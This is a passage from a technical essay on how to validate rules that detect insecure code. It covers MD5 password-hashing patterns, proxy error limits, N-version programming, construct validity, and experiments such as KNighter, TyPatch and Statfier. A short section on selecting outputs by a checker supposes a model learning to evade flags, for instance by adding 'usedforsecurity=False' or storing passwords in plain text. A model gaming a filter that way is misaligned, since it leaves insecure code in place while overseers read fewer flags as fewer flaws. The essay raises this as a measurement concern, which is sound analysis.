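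One approximation is to divide all possible inputs into groups on which the program is either always right or always wrong, and then test one input from each. Bougé calls the claim that a group behaves this way a uniformity hypothesis. The tester must assume it or prove it by other means, because a finite number of tests cannot establish it.

Half of the hypothesis is sometimes easy to prove for a detection pattern. Pattern A looks for `hashlib.md5(` and ignores whatever follows the bracket, so it treats all lines containing that text alike. But the correct answer differs among those lines, because some hash passwords and others hash files. To get a uniform group, the pattern's author would have to separate these two uses, which the pattern does not do.

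Hamlet and Taylor explain why this difficulty is hard to avoid. They divide inputs by what a program does with them and by what it should do. A checker has only two possible answers, so the division yields four groups: correct flags, correct silences, misses and false alarms. The checker is correct exactly when there are no misses or false alarms. Adding more examples that the checker gets right only confirms that the first two groups are not empty, which was never in doubt. To prove that the other two are empty, the checker's author has to reason about the pattern and all possible code, and the examples contribute nothing to that proof.

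The theory also assumes that someone can tell whether the checker's answer is right. This is usually possible for MD5 calls, but two careful people may disagree about whether advice is dangerous or a summary is misleading. When they disagree, passing even a perfect suite would prove only that the checker agrees with whoever wrote the labels.

### What a self-test does well

The self-test is still worth running because it takes little effort to write, takes almost none to run, and is good at catching severe errors. If a checker errs on a share *f* of a certain kind of output, *n* random samples of that kind expose the error with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Five random negative samples have a 97% chance of exposing a rule that flags half of all acceptable output, but only a 5% chance of exposing one that flags 1% of it.

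A dead rule, one that never fires, is the clearest example of a mistake that a self-test catches. If the author has typed `mdf` for `md5`, a single positive example reveals the error. Without that example, it might go unnoticed for months, because most output is acceptable and a dead rule looks much the same as a working rule that has found no violations.

Hamlet and Taylor criticise testing by category, but they still call it an essential part of software development and the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. In one series of their simulations, random tests were always at least 80% as likely to find a failure as the same number of tests spread over categories of input. Testing by category had a clear advantage only when it put more tests where failures were likely. The simulations rest on assumed failure rates, so the exact figures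 may not apply to detection patterns, but the results suggest that adding a near-miss negative is more useful than adding another routine sample.

Examples also record what the author meant. Goodenough and Gerhart noted that the analysis needed to define reliable tests can help check a program's design and specification. The next person to edit the MD5 rule can see from the label on the file checksum example whether the rule is about MD5 or about passwords.

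## Why a proxy loses information and carries its author's assumptions

The file checksum remained a false alarm under all three versions of the MD5 rule. Better pattern-writing would not have helped, because the call alone doesn't contain enough information to identify the false alarm. The SHA-256 sample that Semgrep labels as good reflects a mistaken assumption instead, since the code shows which hash it uses. Checking more of the output would fix the checksum error but not the SHA-256 label, so it helps to treat lost information and mistaken assumptions separately.

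### The lowest error a proxy allows

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs that all contain the line `h = hashlib.md5(data)`. In 30 of them, `data` is a password. In the other 70, it is the contents of a file, and the hash is a harmless checksum. A checker that reads only this line receives the same input all 100 times. Always flagging it raises 70 false alarms, and never flagging it misses 30 flaws. Flagging it at random with probability *q* produces 30 + 40*q* errors on average, so no rule that reads only this line can expect fewer than 30 errors.

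To put this generally, let *Y* be whether the output is flawed, *X* the whole output with its context, and *T* the part that the checker reads, or any feature it computes from *X*. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, *T* cannot carry more information about *Y* than *X* does:

*I*(*Y*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*).

*I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, a reader starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a given output is flawed. Reading the line removes none of it, because the line is the same in all 100 outputs. If the rest of the file always shows where `data` came from, reading the whole file removes all 0.88 bits. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the rest of *X* adds no information about *Y* once *T* is known.

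The inequality concerns how much information an output contains, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. Parsing a program or running it can make a flaw much easier to find. A language model's knowledge of security also helps it interpret what it reads, but the model can't use that knowledge to work out what `data` holds if the part it reads contains no clue.

The lowest possible error rate follows from the same reasoning as the 30 misses. All outputs with the same *T* look alike to the checker, so it does best to give whichever answer is right for most of them. It is then wrong about the minority, and averaging over all values of *T* gives

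lowest error rate = average of min(P(flawed | *T*), P(acceptable | *T*)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, devote a chapter to it.

The first MD5 rule checked only whether each snippet contained `hashlib.md5(`. In the invented batch of 10,000 snippets, 90 contained it and 60 of those were flawed, so flagging them was the better choice and led to 30 errors. Of the other 9,910, 140 were flawed, so not flagging them was better and led to 140 errors. The formula therefore gives a minimum of 170 errors, or 1.7%, for any rule that uses only this fact. The first MD5 rule already achieves that minimum, but it misses 140 of the 200 flaws, or 70%.

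To do better, the checker has to read more. The table returns to the 100 identical lines and supposes that the checker can also use some other feature of the file:

| What the checker reads | Groups it can distinguish | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---:|
| The line | 30 flawed, 70 acceptable | 30 |
| The line and the length of the file | Long: 20 flawed, 30 acceptable. Short: 10 flawed, 40 acceptable | 30 |
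| The line and the name of the function around it | Mentions passwords: 27 flawed, 13 acceptable. Other: 3 flawed, 57 acceptable | 16 |
| The whole file, if it always shows where `data` came from | 30 flawed. 70 acceptable | 0 |

An extra feature never raises the minimum error rate, but it may not lower it either. Length carries some information, because long files are flawed twice as often as short ones. But most long files are still acceptable, so the best choice is to flag neither group. Length would still help a reviewer with time for only 50 files, who would find 20 flawed files by checking long ones and about 15 by choosing at random.

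The formula counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as a false alarm, flagging all 100 outputs becomes the better choice. For stored passwords, that seems reasonable. But changing the weights only changes which errors the checker makes. However it treats the line, it flags the same share of flawed outputs as of acceptable ones on average, just like the coin toss in the discrimination test.

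Sometimes even the whole output is not enough to judge whether it contains a flaw. If a model writes a general function that returns an MD5 hash, whether the function is a flaw depends on how the user later uses it, which the conversation may never mention.

### Two samples that prove a rule must read more

A self-test can prove that a checker reads too little. Take these two samples:

```python
# must flag
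data = request.form["password"].encode()
h = hashlib.md5(data)
user.save(h.hexdigest())

# must not flag
data = open("backup.zip", "rb").read()
h = hashlib.md5(data)
print(h.hexdigest())
```

Any rule that uses only the middle line classifies both samples the same way, so if both labels are right, the rule is wrong about one of them. This is true even if the samples weren't chosen at random.

The two samples match in everything the rule checks and differ elsewhere. An author can look for such pairs by asking, for each bad example, whether changing something the rule doesn't check would make it harmless. If so, the author can stop adjusting the pattern and decide what else the rule should check, or settle for a narrower claim. The pair does not show how much the limitation matters in practice. If only one such line in a thousand handled a password, the minimum error rate would be 0.1%.

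A language model acting as judge can read the whole conversation, so *T* is nearly the same as *X* and lost information is rarely its main problem. If the judge approves storing a password with plain SHA-256, it had the relevant text and misjudged it.

### When a rule and its examples share a mistake

A rule's author writes a pattern to match their idea of the flaw, then labels examples using the same idea. When the pattern and labels agree, this shows that the author applied the idea consistently. But if the idea differs from the actual flaw, the pattern and labels are wrong in the same places, and the test still passes.

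Suppose an author misjudges one kind of code in ten. If a second person labelled the examples and made mistakes at the same rate but independently, the labels would contradict nine in ten of the author's errors, provided the suite covered them. If the author wrote the labels, they would contradict none. How much a second person helps in practice depends on whether two people's mistakes are independent, which software engineers have tested.

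They were interested in N-version programming, proposed in 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer counts as correct. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Some supporters also wanted to use it for testing, by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, without anyone working out the right answer. A self-test relies on agreement in a similar way.

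Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of the assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

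The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

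About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail after rounding. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible angles at a point, 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. Taking the same class doesn't explain the shared faults either, since in their preliminary analysis they found every one of them at both universities.

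Some researchers have suggested that unique faults may be easier to catch during testing, which leaves the common ones. Self-tests probably have a similar effect. When the pattern and a label disagree, the author notices and fixes one of them, so the remaining errors are those where the two agree.

The experiment used one problem, fairly short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. A second version is still useful, because half of the faults were unique and a comparison with another program could expose them. Similarly, having someone else write the examples for a detection pattern is worthwhile but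 will not catch every misconception. A single author who writes both the pattern and its examples is likely to do worse than these students, who worked separately.

### When one model writes both

A language model can now write a rule and its examples in a single request. Models have also made extra versions easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. It is doubtful that the errors in these versions are any more independent than the students' errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites several studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes.

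Their own experiment tested whether models classify their own examples consistently. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write an invalid example of a concept such as Bayes' rule, without saying that it was invalid. They then showed the text to the same model in a new prompt and asked whether it was an invalid example. This is close to writing a negative example and then checking the label. On average, the models classified 83% of their invalid examples as invalid and 94% of their valid ones as valid. Mistral Large classified only 28% of its invalid examples correctly, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Repeated runs across the whole set of tests usually gave the same result, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

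When a model rejects its own example, either the example or the verdict is wrong. If the 83% figure applied to code samples, and each sample were independent, a suite of five negative examples would have a 61% chance of including at least one that the model would reject. The concepts in the experiment came from general, medical and financial questions, so the rate for security flaws could be quite different, and newer models may do better. But asking the model to relabel its examples in a fresh prompt takes little effort and would expose some of these errors.

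The examples on which the model agrees with itself are harder to assess, because nobody checked whether they were right. The consistent answer was also "yes" in both cases, so a model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

They also measured how often each model repeated 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. This is weak evidence that consistency does harm, because the study was observational, included at most ten models, and found that within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. But it does count against using a model's agreement with itself as a sign that it is right. A model judge that scores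 answers against its own wrong solution has the same problem.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long tested for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They usually checked a test by comparing it with a criterion, an independent measure of the same quality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that the criterion may be no better than the test. In its example, a psychologist measures "compulsive rigidity" by counting the dots in a patient's copy of a drawing, and compares the count with a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a measure as the psychiatrist's rating. If the two measures usually agree, the psychologist can conclude that they have something in common,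 but not that it is rigidity.

The labels in a self-test serve as the criterion for the pattern, and they can be proxies too. Cronbach and Meehl proposed looking beyond any single criterion. A quality such as anxiety, which they called a construct, gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other things, some of them observable. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them. A test of anxiety should correlate with sweating before an exam and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but very little with social class. Each successful prediction makes the scores harder to explain in some other way.

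The network around weak password storage predicts that a thief can recover badly stored passwords with little computation. A team could test the rule by running the same guessing program on the stored strings produced by flagged and unflagged snippets. If the rule detects weak storage, the flagged strings should be easier to crack. The MD5 rule would fail this test if the unflagged group included plain SHA-256 hashes or plain-text passwords, which need no guessing. The rule's own examples could not reveal this failure, because the same author chose both the examples and the pattern.

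Cronbach and Meehl also noted that someone who rejects the author's theory cannot accept the author's validation. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them. Similarly, Bearer's objection to MD5 is that two inputs can share a hash. Examples based on that objection are of little use to a team worried about guessing speed, so the team will have to validate the rule for itself.

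*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into computer science. It discusses software that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care, with higher costs taken as a sign of greater need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost fails on content validity, because it leaves out part of need, and on discriminant validity, because it also reflects access to care. The MD5 rule has both weaknesses, since it misses plain-text passwords and matches file checksums.

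Comparing one measure with another is useful only if the second is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests instead of crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same. They warn that this agreement creates a "false sense of security". A self-test written by the rule's author can mislead in the same way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges.

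This kind of validation takes a lot of work, and even psychologists often skip it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### When a proxy is good enough

One could argue that being a proxy is no objection to a rule, because every measure is a proxy. Even height depends on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether hair and shoes should count, and whether standing height is the right measure for someone who uses a wheelchair. A proxy can also become better than the measure it replaced. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first judged temperature by touch. A rising column of mercury doesn't resemble heat, but it roughly matched what people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of the same material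 melted at nearly the same reading each time. Physicists later explained why mercury expands, and people now trust a thermometer over their hand when the two disagree.

This reply is right but incomplete. Validity is a matter of degree, but people came to trust the thermometer because of evidence that did not depend on touch. Similar evidence, for instance from the guessing test, could justify trust in the MD5 rule, but agreement with its author's labels is not that sort of evidence.

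An author can also avoid the problem by claiming less. If the target property is "this code calls MD5", all 100 identical lines have it, the line contains everything the checker needs, and the lowest possible error is zero. This rule is adequate for a team that wants to remove MD5 from its code, but narrowing the claim doesn't make the rule better at finding insecure passwords.

### Selecting outputs by the proxy

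A proxy can work reasonably well until people use it to choose outputs. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Simply filtering outputs with a checker is enough to cause this.

Suppose that a model stores passwords with MD5 in 40 of every 100 attempts, with plain SHA-256 in another 40 and with scrypt in the remaining 20. A team runs a flawless MD5 rule and asks the model to try again whenever the rule fires. If the model keeps choosing in the same proportions, the team ends up with 67 SHA-256 outputs and 33 scrypt outputs:

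| Per 100 outputs | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 0 |
| Flawed | 80 | 67 |
| Flawed but not flagged | 40 | 67 |

The filter reduced the number of flawed outputs. But while the flag rate fell from 40% to zero, the flaw rate fell only from 80% to 67%, and the rule cannot detect any of the remaining flaws.

The gap can grow further if the model learns to avoid flags, such as by storing passwords in plain text, as the repair in Rashidi's example did. A model could also keep MD5 and add `usedforsecurity=False`, which would stop Semgrep's broad rule from flagging it. That setting is much less informative when a model adds it to get past a filter than when a programmer uses it honestly.

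Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test still measures something useful, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. Similarly, a drop in MD5 flags is good news if the model has switched to scrypt, but not if it has switched to SHA-256. The flag count is the same in both cases, so the team has to examine the accepted outputs with a method that wasn't used to select them.

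## Experiments that try patterns on material they were not built from

Language models have made it easier to study how well rules work on held-out material, because a model can write hundreds of rules in the time a person needs to write a few. But held-out material can differ in several ways from the material a rule was built from, and a rule that works well on one kind may fail on another.

### New models and new tasks

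*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 173 programming tasks in five languages. One task asks for a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. If the function doesn't check the prefix properly, a user can enter `evil.com#` and send the request to a different site.

The tasks come from two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench, whose tests run each program to see whether it works and then attack it. Han and colleagues counted a program as insecure if it worked but failed at least one security test, so their labels don't depend on any text pattern. Of the 1,038 programs, 888 worked, and 324 of those were insecure, with flaws in 20 categories.

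They first ran Semgrep's official rules on the 888 programs. Then they had an agent built on the model GLM-5.3 write new rules from the programs of two of the six models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Rules | Recall | Precision | Insecure programs flagged, of 324 | False alarms, of 564 secure programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official Semgrep rules | 36.7% | 59.8% | 119 | 80 |
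| Rules written from two models' programs | 99.7% | 98.2% | 323 | 6 |

The official rules did poorly partly because they covered only 13 of the 20 categories, and Semgrep's registry has no default security rules for C++. Their recall also depends on the language. On a separate set of 2,878 samples, the rules detected 68% of the vulnerable Python samples but only about 10% of those in JavaScript and Java.

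The new rules seem almost perfect, both on the programs they came from and on others. They caught 188 of the 189 insecure programs (99.5%) from the other four models, whose programs the agent never saw. This looks like a successful test on held-out material.

Han and colleagues then held out a random half of the tasks instead. The rules the agent wrote from the other half had a recall of 97.0% on that half and 7.0% on the held-out half. The official rules had a recall of 36.7% over all the tasks, so they would probably have done better on the held-out half.

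### Why holding out models hid the problem

Different models often solve the same task in similar ways, because the prompt usually fixes the function's name and inputs, and sometimes the library. For example, if a prompt asks for a password hash in a variable called `stored`, all six models will use that name. Pattern C, which looks for `stored = .*hexdigest`, will then flag every program that uses MD5, including those from models whose code the pattern's author never saw. If the next prompt calls the variable `digest`, the pattern will flag none of the programs that use MD5.

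The 888 programs are therefore up to six answers to each of 173 tasks, so they are not independent samples. Holding out four models shows that the rules work on new answers to the same tasks. Holding out a random half of the programs would have been no better, because if a held-out program's task has six working answers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other five was used to write the rules.

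What to hold out depends on what will be new when someone uses the rules. A team that tests each new model on the same fixed prompts can hold out models, but a team that checks a coding assistant should hold out tasks, because it will meet new requests every day. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures don't limit overfitting to tasks, and they describe the rules as specific to their corpus.

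The 7.0% may exaggerate how badly model-written rules generalise. The 20 categories of flaw and five languages make 100 possible combinations, with fewer than two tasks for each on average. A pattern for a Java database call does not match Python, so for many held-out tasks the agent may have seen no example of the same flaw in the same language. The result also comes from only one random split. Still, the fall from 97.0% to 7.0% is too large to dismiss, and the 99.5% on new models did not indicate it.

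### Holding out labels, later code and whole projects

In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote security queries for 1,230 small Python programs from the OWASP Benchmark and a second model criticised the results. Neither saw the labels showing which programs were vulnerable. Over eight runs, the queries reached a mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.742. CodeQL scored 0.30 with its standard queries and 0.70 after a model had tuned them using the labels, but the 0.70 was measured on the same programs used for tuning.

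Hiding the labels prevents a model from copying the answers, but the queries can still overfit to the benchmark's coding conventions. One query looks for unsafe searches of XML documents. After the critic flagged some false alarms, the first model exempted any call containing `name=`, because the safe programs passed their values in that form. The query could still raise false alarms on safe code elsewhere that uses a different name, and it would miss an unsafe search containing `@name=`.

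In a small pilot, Melo and colleagues tested queries on later versions of the code they were written from. They took 19 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 12 Python projects and had a model write queries from the version of each project just before the vulnerability appeared. They then checked whether the queries flagged the vulnerability once it was in the code. Of the 17 vulnerabilities in projects that had their own queries, those queries caught 9, and queries from other projects caught one more. The twelfth project had no queries of its own, and no query caught either of its two vulnerabilities.

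| Experiment | New in the test | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---:|
| Han and colleagues | Models | 188 of 189 |
| Han and colleagues | Tasks | 7.0% |
| Melo and colleagues | Later code in the same project | 9 of 17 |
| Melo and colleagues | A project with no queries of its own | 0 of 2 |

The rows differ in their flaws, tools and labels, so only the first two are directly comparable. The pilot is also too small to show that queries fail on other projects. The earlier versions predate the flaws, but the model that wrote the queries may not, so its training data could have included descriptions of some of those flaws.

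### Checkers written from Linux bug fixes

Code from before and after a bug fix forms a minimal pair, and the rest of the program can serve as new material. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has over 30 million lines of code. The system gives a language model one past fix and asks it to describe the bug, plan a checker and write the checker's code. The checker runs inside the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows the possible paths through a C program. KNighter tests each checker on the files that the fix changed, as they were before and after it, with a limit of ten attempts.

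One fix added a missing check on the result of `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory. The function returns a null pointer if no memory is available, and a program that uses this pointer without checking it can crash. KNighter's checker looks for other places where this check is missing, and it found three new bugs. The function appears over 7,000 times in the kernel, so having a model read every use would have been expensive.

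Yang and colleagues ran KNighter on 61 fixes and obtained a valid checker for 39. For the other 22, they traced the failure to a wrong description of the bug in 2 cases, a wrong plan in 7 and faulty code in 13. In those 13, the model had understood the bug and planned a suitable checker but did not manage to write it.

Of the 273 failed attempts, 65 produced a checker that did not compile and one produced a checker that crashed. The other 207 checkers ran but failed to separate the two versions. Of these, 173 flagged neither version and 34 flagged both, so the most common error was missing the only positive example.

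Yang and colleagues suggest that many of the 173 could still be useful, because a checker may miss its own example due to a peculiarity of that code but detect the same bug elsewhere. This is plausible, since in some failures the compiler had replaced a function call with the function's contents, so the checker could not detect the call. But a checker that can never flag anything would also flag neither version, and they did not test the suggestion. Trying these checkers on other fixes for the same bug would be one way to test it. They had found at least six such fixes for `devm_kzalloc` alone.

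### What KNighter counts as valid

A checker could be required to flag the code before the fix and stay silent afterwards, but KNighter's definition is looser. If *B* is the number of reports on the changed files before the fix and *A* is the number afterwards, a checker is valid when

*B* > *A* and *A* < 50.

A checker that produces 40 reports before the fix and 39 afterwards therefore counts as valid, even if all 39 are false alarms. The formula also doesn't identify which report disappeared, so if the fix deleted an unrelated line that the checker had wrongly flagged, the count would fall and the checker would pass without having found the bug.

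The fixed files are known to lack one bug, but they may contain others of the same kind, which a good checker should report. A better definition of success would therefore consider where the reports are, rather than require that there be none. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a definition for model-written CodeQL queries, which are based on known vulnerabilities in Java projects and trace how data moves through a program. A query succeeds if at least one path it reports before the fix runs through the code that the fix changed, and no path it reports after the fix does. Reports elsewhere don't count, so a successful query can still raise any number of false alarms there. QLCoder produced a successful query for 53.4% of 176 vulnerabilities.

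### From the changed files to the whole kernel

Next, Yang and colleagues ran the 39 valid checkers on the whole kernel. They judged 26 usable as written and another 11 usable after refinement, while 2 failed. A checker was usable if it produced fewer than 20 reports, or if a model that reviewed five of its reports found at most one false alarm. During refinement, a model rewrote the checker to exclude the false alarms found in the review and then tested it again on the original pair.

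A checker could meet this standard by rarely reporting anything. Of the 37 usable checkers, 16 reported nothing in the whole kernel. Developers may already have fixed every other instance of the bugs these checkers target, but a checker that recognised only its own example would also have reported nothing.

The remaining 21 checkers produced reports, which a model sorted into likely bugs and false alarms. Yang and colleagues checked the 90 that it kept and found that 61 were real bugs and 29 were false alarms, a precision of 68%. They give three causes for the false alarms:

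| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---:|
| The description of the bug was too imprecise to apply to other code | 5 |
| The description was right, but the checker applied it too broadly | 6 |
| The checker lost track of a condition, such as an earlier check of the pointer | 18 |

The 5 cases with an imprecise description are failures of validation, and the other 24 are failures of verification. All of these checkers had passed the test on their original pairs. In one pair, the program could release a pointer before giving it a value. The checker built from that pair flagged pointers that start without a value, including one that received a value on every path before anything used it. A near-miss negative of this kind would have exposed the error, but the fix did not supply one.

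The 68% also depends heavily on the model that sorted the reports. In a separate test on 79 reports from the valid checkers, 7 were real bugs. The model kept all 7, along with 22 false alarms, so precision rose from 9% to 24%. Seven bugs are too few to show that the model rarely discards real ones. Even if they were a random sample, its recall could be as low as 65%. Refinement also used some of the kernel's code, so the kernel is not entirely held out.

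On the other hand, KNighter has found 92 new bugs in the kernel, of which developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57. Sixteen have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average, and Smatch, a checker that experts wrote for the kernel, found none of them. Some of the checkers that found these bugs were built from 100 further fixes for null pointers, so not all 92 bugs can be credited to checkers built from the original 61 fixes.

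This is much stronger evidence than a passed self-test, because the bugs were not in the examples and the developers who confirmed them had no part in writing the checkers. It shows that a checker built from a single pair can generalise. It doesn't measure the checkers' recall, since nobody knows how many bugs of these kinds the kernel contains.

### Limiting what the model may write

If most failures come from faulty checker code, one remedy is to have the model write less of it. In *TyPatch* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026), the model describes only the bug, in a fixed format called a typestate rule, and a program shared by all the rules does the analysis. A typestate rule lists the states an object can be in and the operations that move it from one state to another. For `devm_kzalloc`, the returned pointer starts as "maybe null". A successful check changes it to "not null", and using it while it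 is still "maybe null" is a bug. The shared program follows the pointer through the code, even if the programmer copies it to another variable.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with another missing check after `devm_kzalloc`. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produce ten KNighter checkers each. All 20 plans identified the missing check and all 20 checkers compiled, but only 2 distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code. With TyPatch, each model wrote a suitable rule on its first attempt.

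TyPatch checks a rule's form more strictly than KNighter does, but not its behaviour. It checks that the rule has the required parts, that the functions it names occur in the fix or the surrounding code, that its listed operations lead to the state it defines as a bug, and that the shared program can run it. None of these checks runs the rule on the code before and after the fix, so TyPatch could accept a rule that misses its own example, whereas KNighter would reject it.

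Wang and colleagues reviewed all 249 rules that three models had written from 100 fixes, and judged 236 to be faithful to the bug in the fix. The other 13 had passed validation, although most tracked the wrong object or looked for the wrong operation. These 13 produced 340 findings in the kernel, one of which was a real bug. Running each rule on the code from before and after its fix would probably have exposed several of them, because a rule that tracks the wrong object will often flag both versions or neither.

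However, rules that were faithful to the fix still produced mostly false alarms. The 236 faithful rules produced about 13,800 findings, of which only 1,131 (8%) were real bugs, even after the researchers left out six rules that each gave more than 2,000 reports. The rules still found 559 different bugs, after duplicates between the models were removed, and developers had confirmed 121 of them.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two systems on the same 38 fixes, using the same models and the same version of the kernel:

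| Model | System | Fixes with an accepted rule or checker | Reports | Correct reports | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | TyPatch | 31 | 4,584 | 214 | 4.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | KNighter | 27 | 4,804 | 15 | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | TyPatch | 25 | 1,735 | 158 | 9.11% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | KNighter | 23 | 2,178 | 58 | 2.66% |

TyPatch has the higher precision with both models. The counts of accepted rules are harder to compare, because the systems use different acceptance criteria and KNighter's checkers had to pass a test that was not applied to TyPatch's rules. The comparison also left out the steps in which KNighter refines its checkers and sorts its reports. KNighter's precision here is far below the 68% in its own evaluation, which suggests that those steps accounted for much of that precision, although the models and the kernel version also differed.

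The fixed format also limits the bugs that TyPatch can describe. It cannot express a rule about the size of a buffer, for instance, because such a rule depends on numbers rather than a sequence of operations. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, KNighter made 39 correct reports in four families of bugs for which TyPatch made none. Of TyPatch's 158 correct reports in that run, 141 were about memory or other resources that a program fails to release.

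## Experiments that rewrite examples without removing the flaw

Before testing a checker on new material, someone usually has to find out which samples are flawed. Han and colleagues attacked hundreds of programs to label them, and the KNighter project relied on kernel developers to confirm its bugs. It takes less work to start with a positive example that the checker flags and change how it is written without changing what it does. The flaw is still there, so the checker should still flag it.

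Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The original sample is the seed, the rewritten one is a variant, and the expected link between the two results is a metamorphic relation. If a rewrite preserves the flaw, the seed and the variant have the same correct answer. A checker that answers differently on the two must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If the seed is already labelled and the checker got it right, the error is on the variant, which needs no new label.

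Two of the samples on which patterns A, B and C gave different results were rewrites that kept the flaw. Importing `md5` by name made A miss a password hashed with MD5, and renaming `stored` to `digest` made C miss one. B still catches both because it matches the letters "md5" anywhere. But adding the comment `# replaces md5` to the SHA-256 checksum, a negative example, makes B raise a false alarm.

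Metamorphic testing shows only whether a checker is consistent. A rule that flags everything passes, because it never loses a flag when an example is rewritten. A rewritten example also inherits any mistake in the original's label, such as the "good" label on the SHA-256 passwords in Semgrep's test file. The method is therefore mainly a form of verification and can do little about a mistaken idea of the flaw.

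### Starting from the analyzers' own tests

*Statfier* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested five static analyzers for Java on programs rewritten without removing the flaw: PMD, SpotBugs, SonarQube, CheckStyle and Infer. The original programs came from the analyzers' own test suites and documentation, so the experiment measures fairly directly whether an analyzer that passes its own tests also catches rewritten versions of the same flaws. The test suites alone triggered 87% of the analyzers' 1,624 rules.

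Statfier makes 12 kinds of rewrite. It can move a value into a variable, write `10` as `10 + 0`, wrap a statement in `if (true)` or put a whole class inside another one. It mostly rewrites the lines the analyzer reported and the lines they depend on. When the analyzer gives the same result for a variant as for its seed, Statfier rewrites the variant again.

One of PMD's rules looks for encryption keys written into a program, where anyone with the code can read them. In simplified form, Statfier made these two changes to an example from PMD's test suite:

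```java
// seed: PMD flags it
new SecretKeySpec("my key".getBytes(), "AES");

// first rewrite: PMD still flags it
String str = "my key";
new SecretKeySpec(str.getBytes(), "AES");

// second rewrite: PMD misses it
String str;
str = "my key";
new SecretKeySpec(str.getBytes(), "AES");
```

PMD's developers replied that the rule checked only the value a variable is given in its declaration, and they fixed the rule. The last version assigns the value one line after the declaration.

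Statfier found 79 faults, 44 of them in PMD. Developers had fixed 26, confirmed another 21, and acknowledged 3 more as limitations they would not fix. They had not yet replied about the other 29. They added variants for 26 of the faults to their official test suites as regression tests.

Some of the faults caused false alarms. Another PMD rule warns when a program sets a variable to its default value, which is 0 for a Java character. After Statfier changed `char c = 1` to `char c = 0 + 1`, PMD read only the 0 and raised a warning.

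The 79 faults do not amount to an error rate. Statfier generated roughly 240,000 variants, according to its published comparison of search methods, but Zhang and colleagues grouped the differing results to avoid counting the same fault repeatedly. The number also depends on how lines are chosen, since a version that chose them at random found no faults within the same six-hour limit. Few programmers write `0 + 1`, so some of these faults may hardly matter in practice. The missed encryption key is more worrying, because programmers routinely declare a variable on one line and fill it on the next.

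### Rewrites that change more than the form

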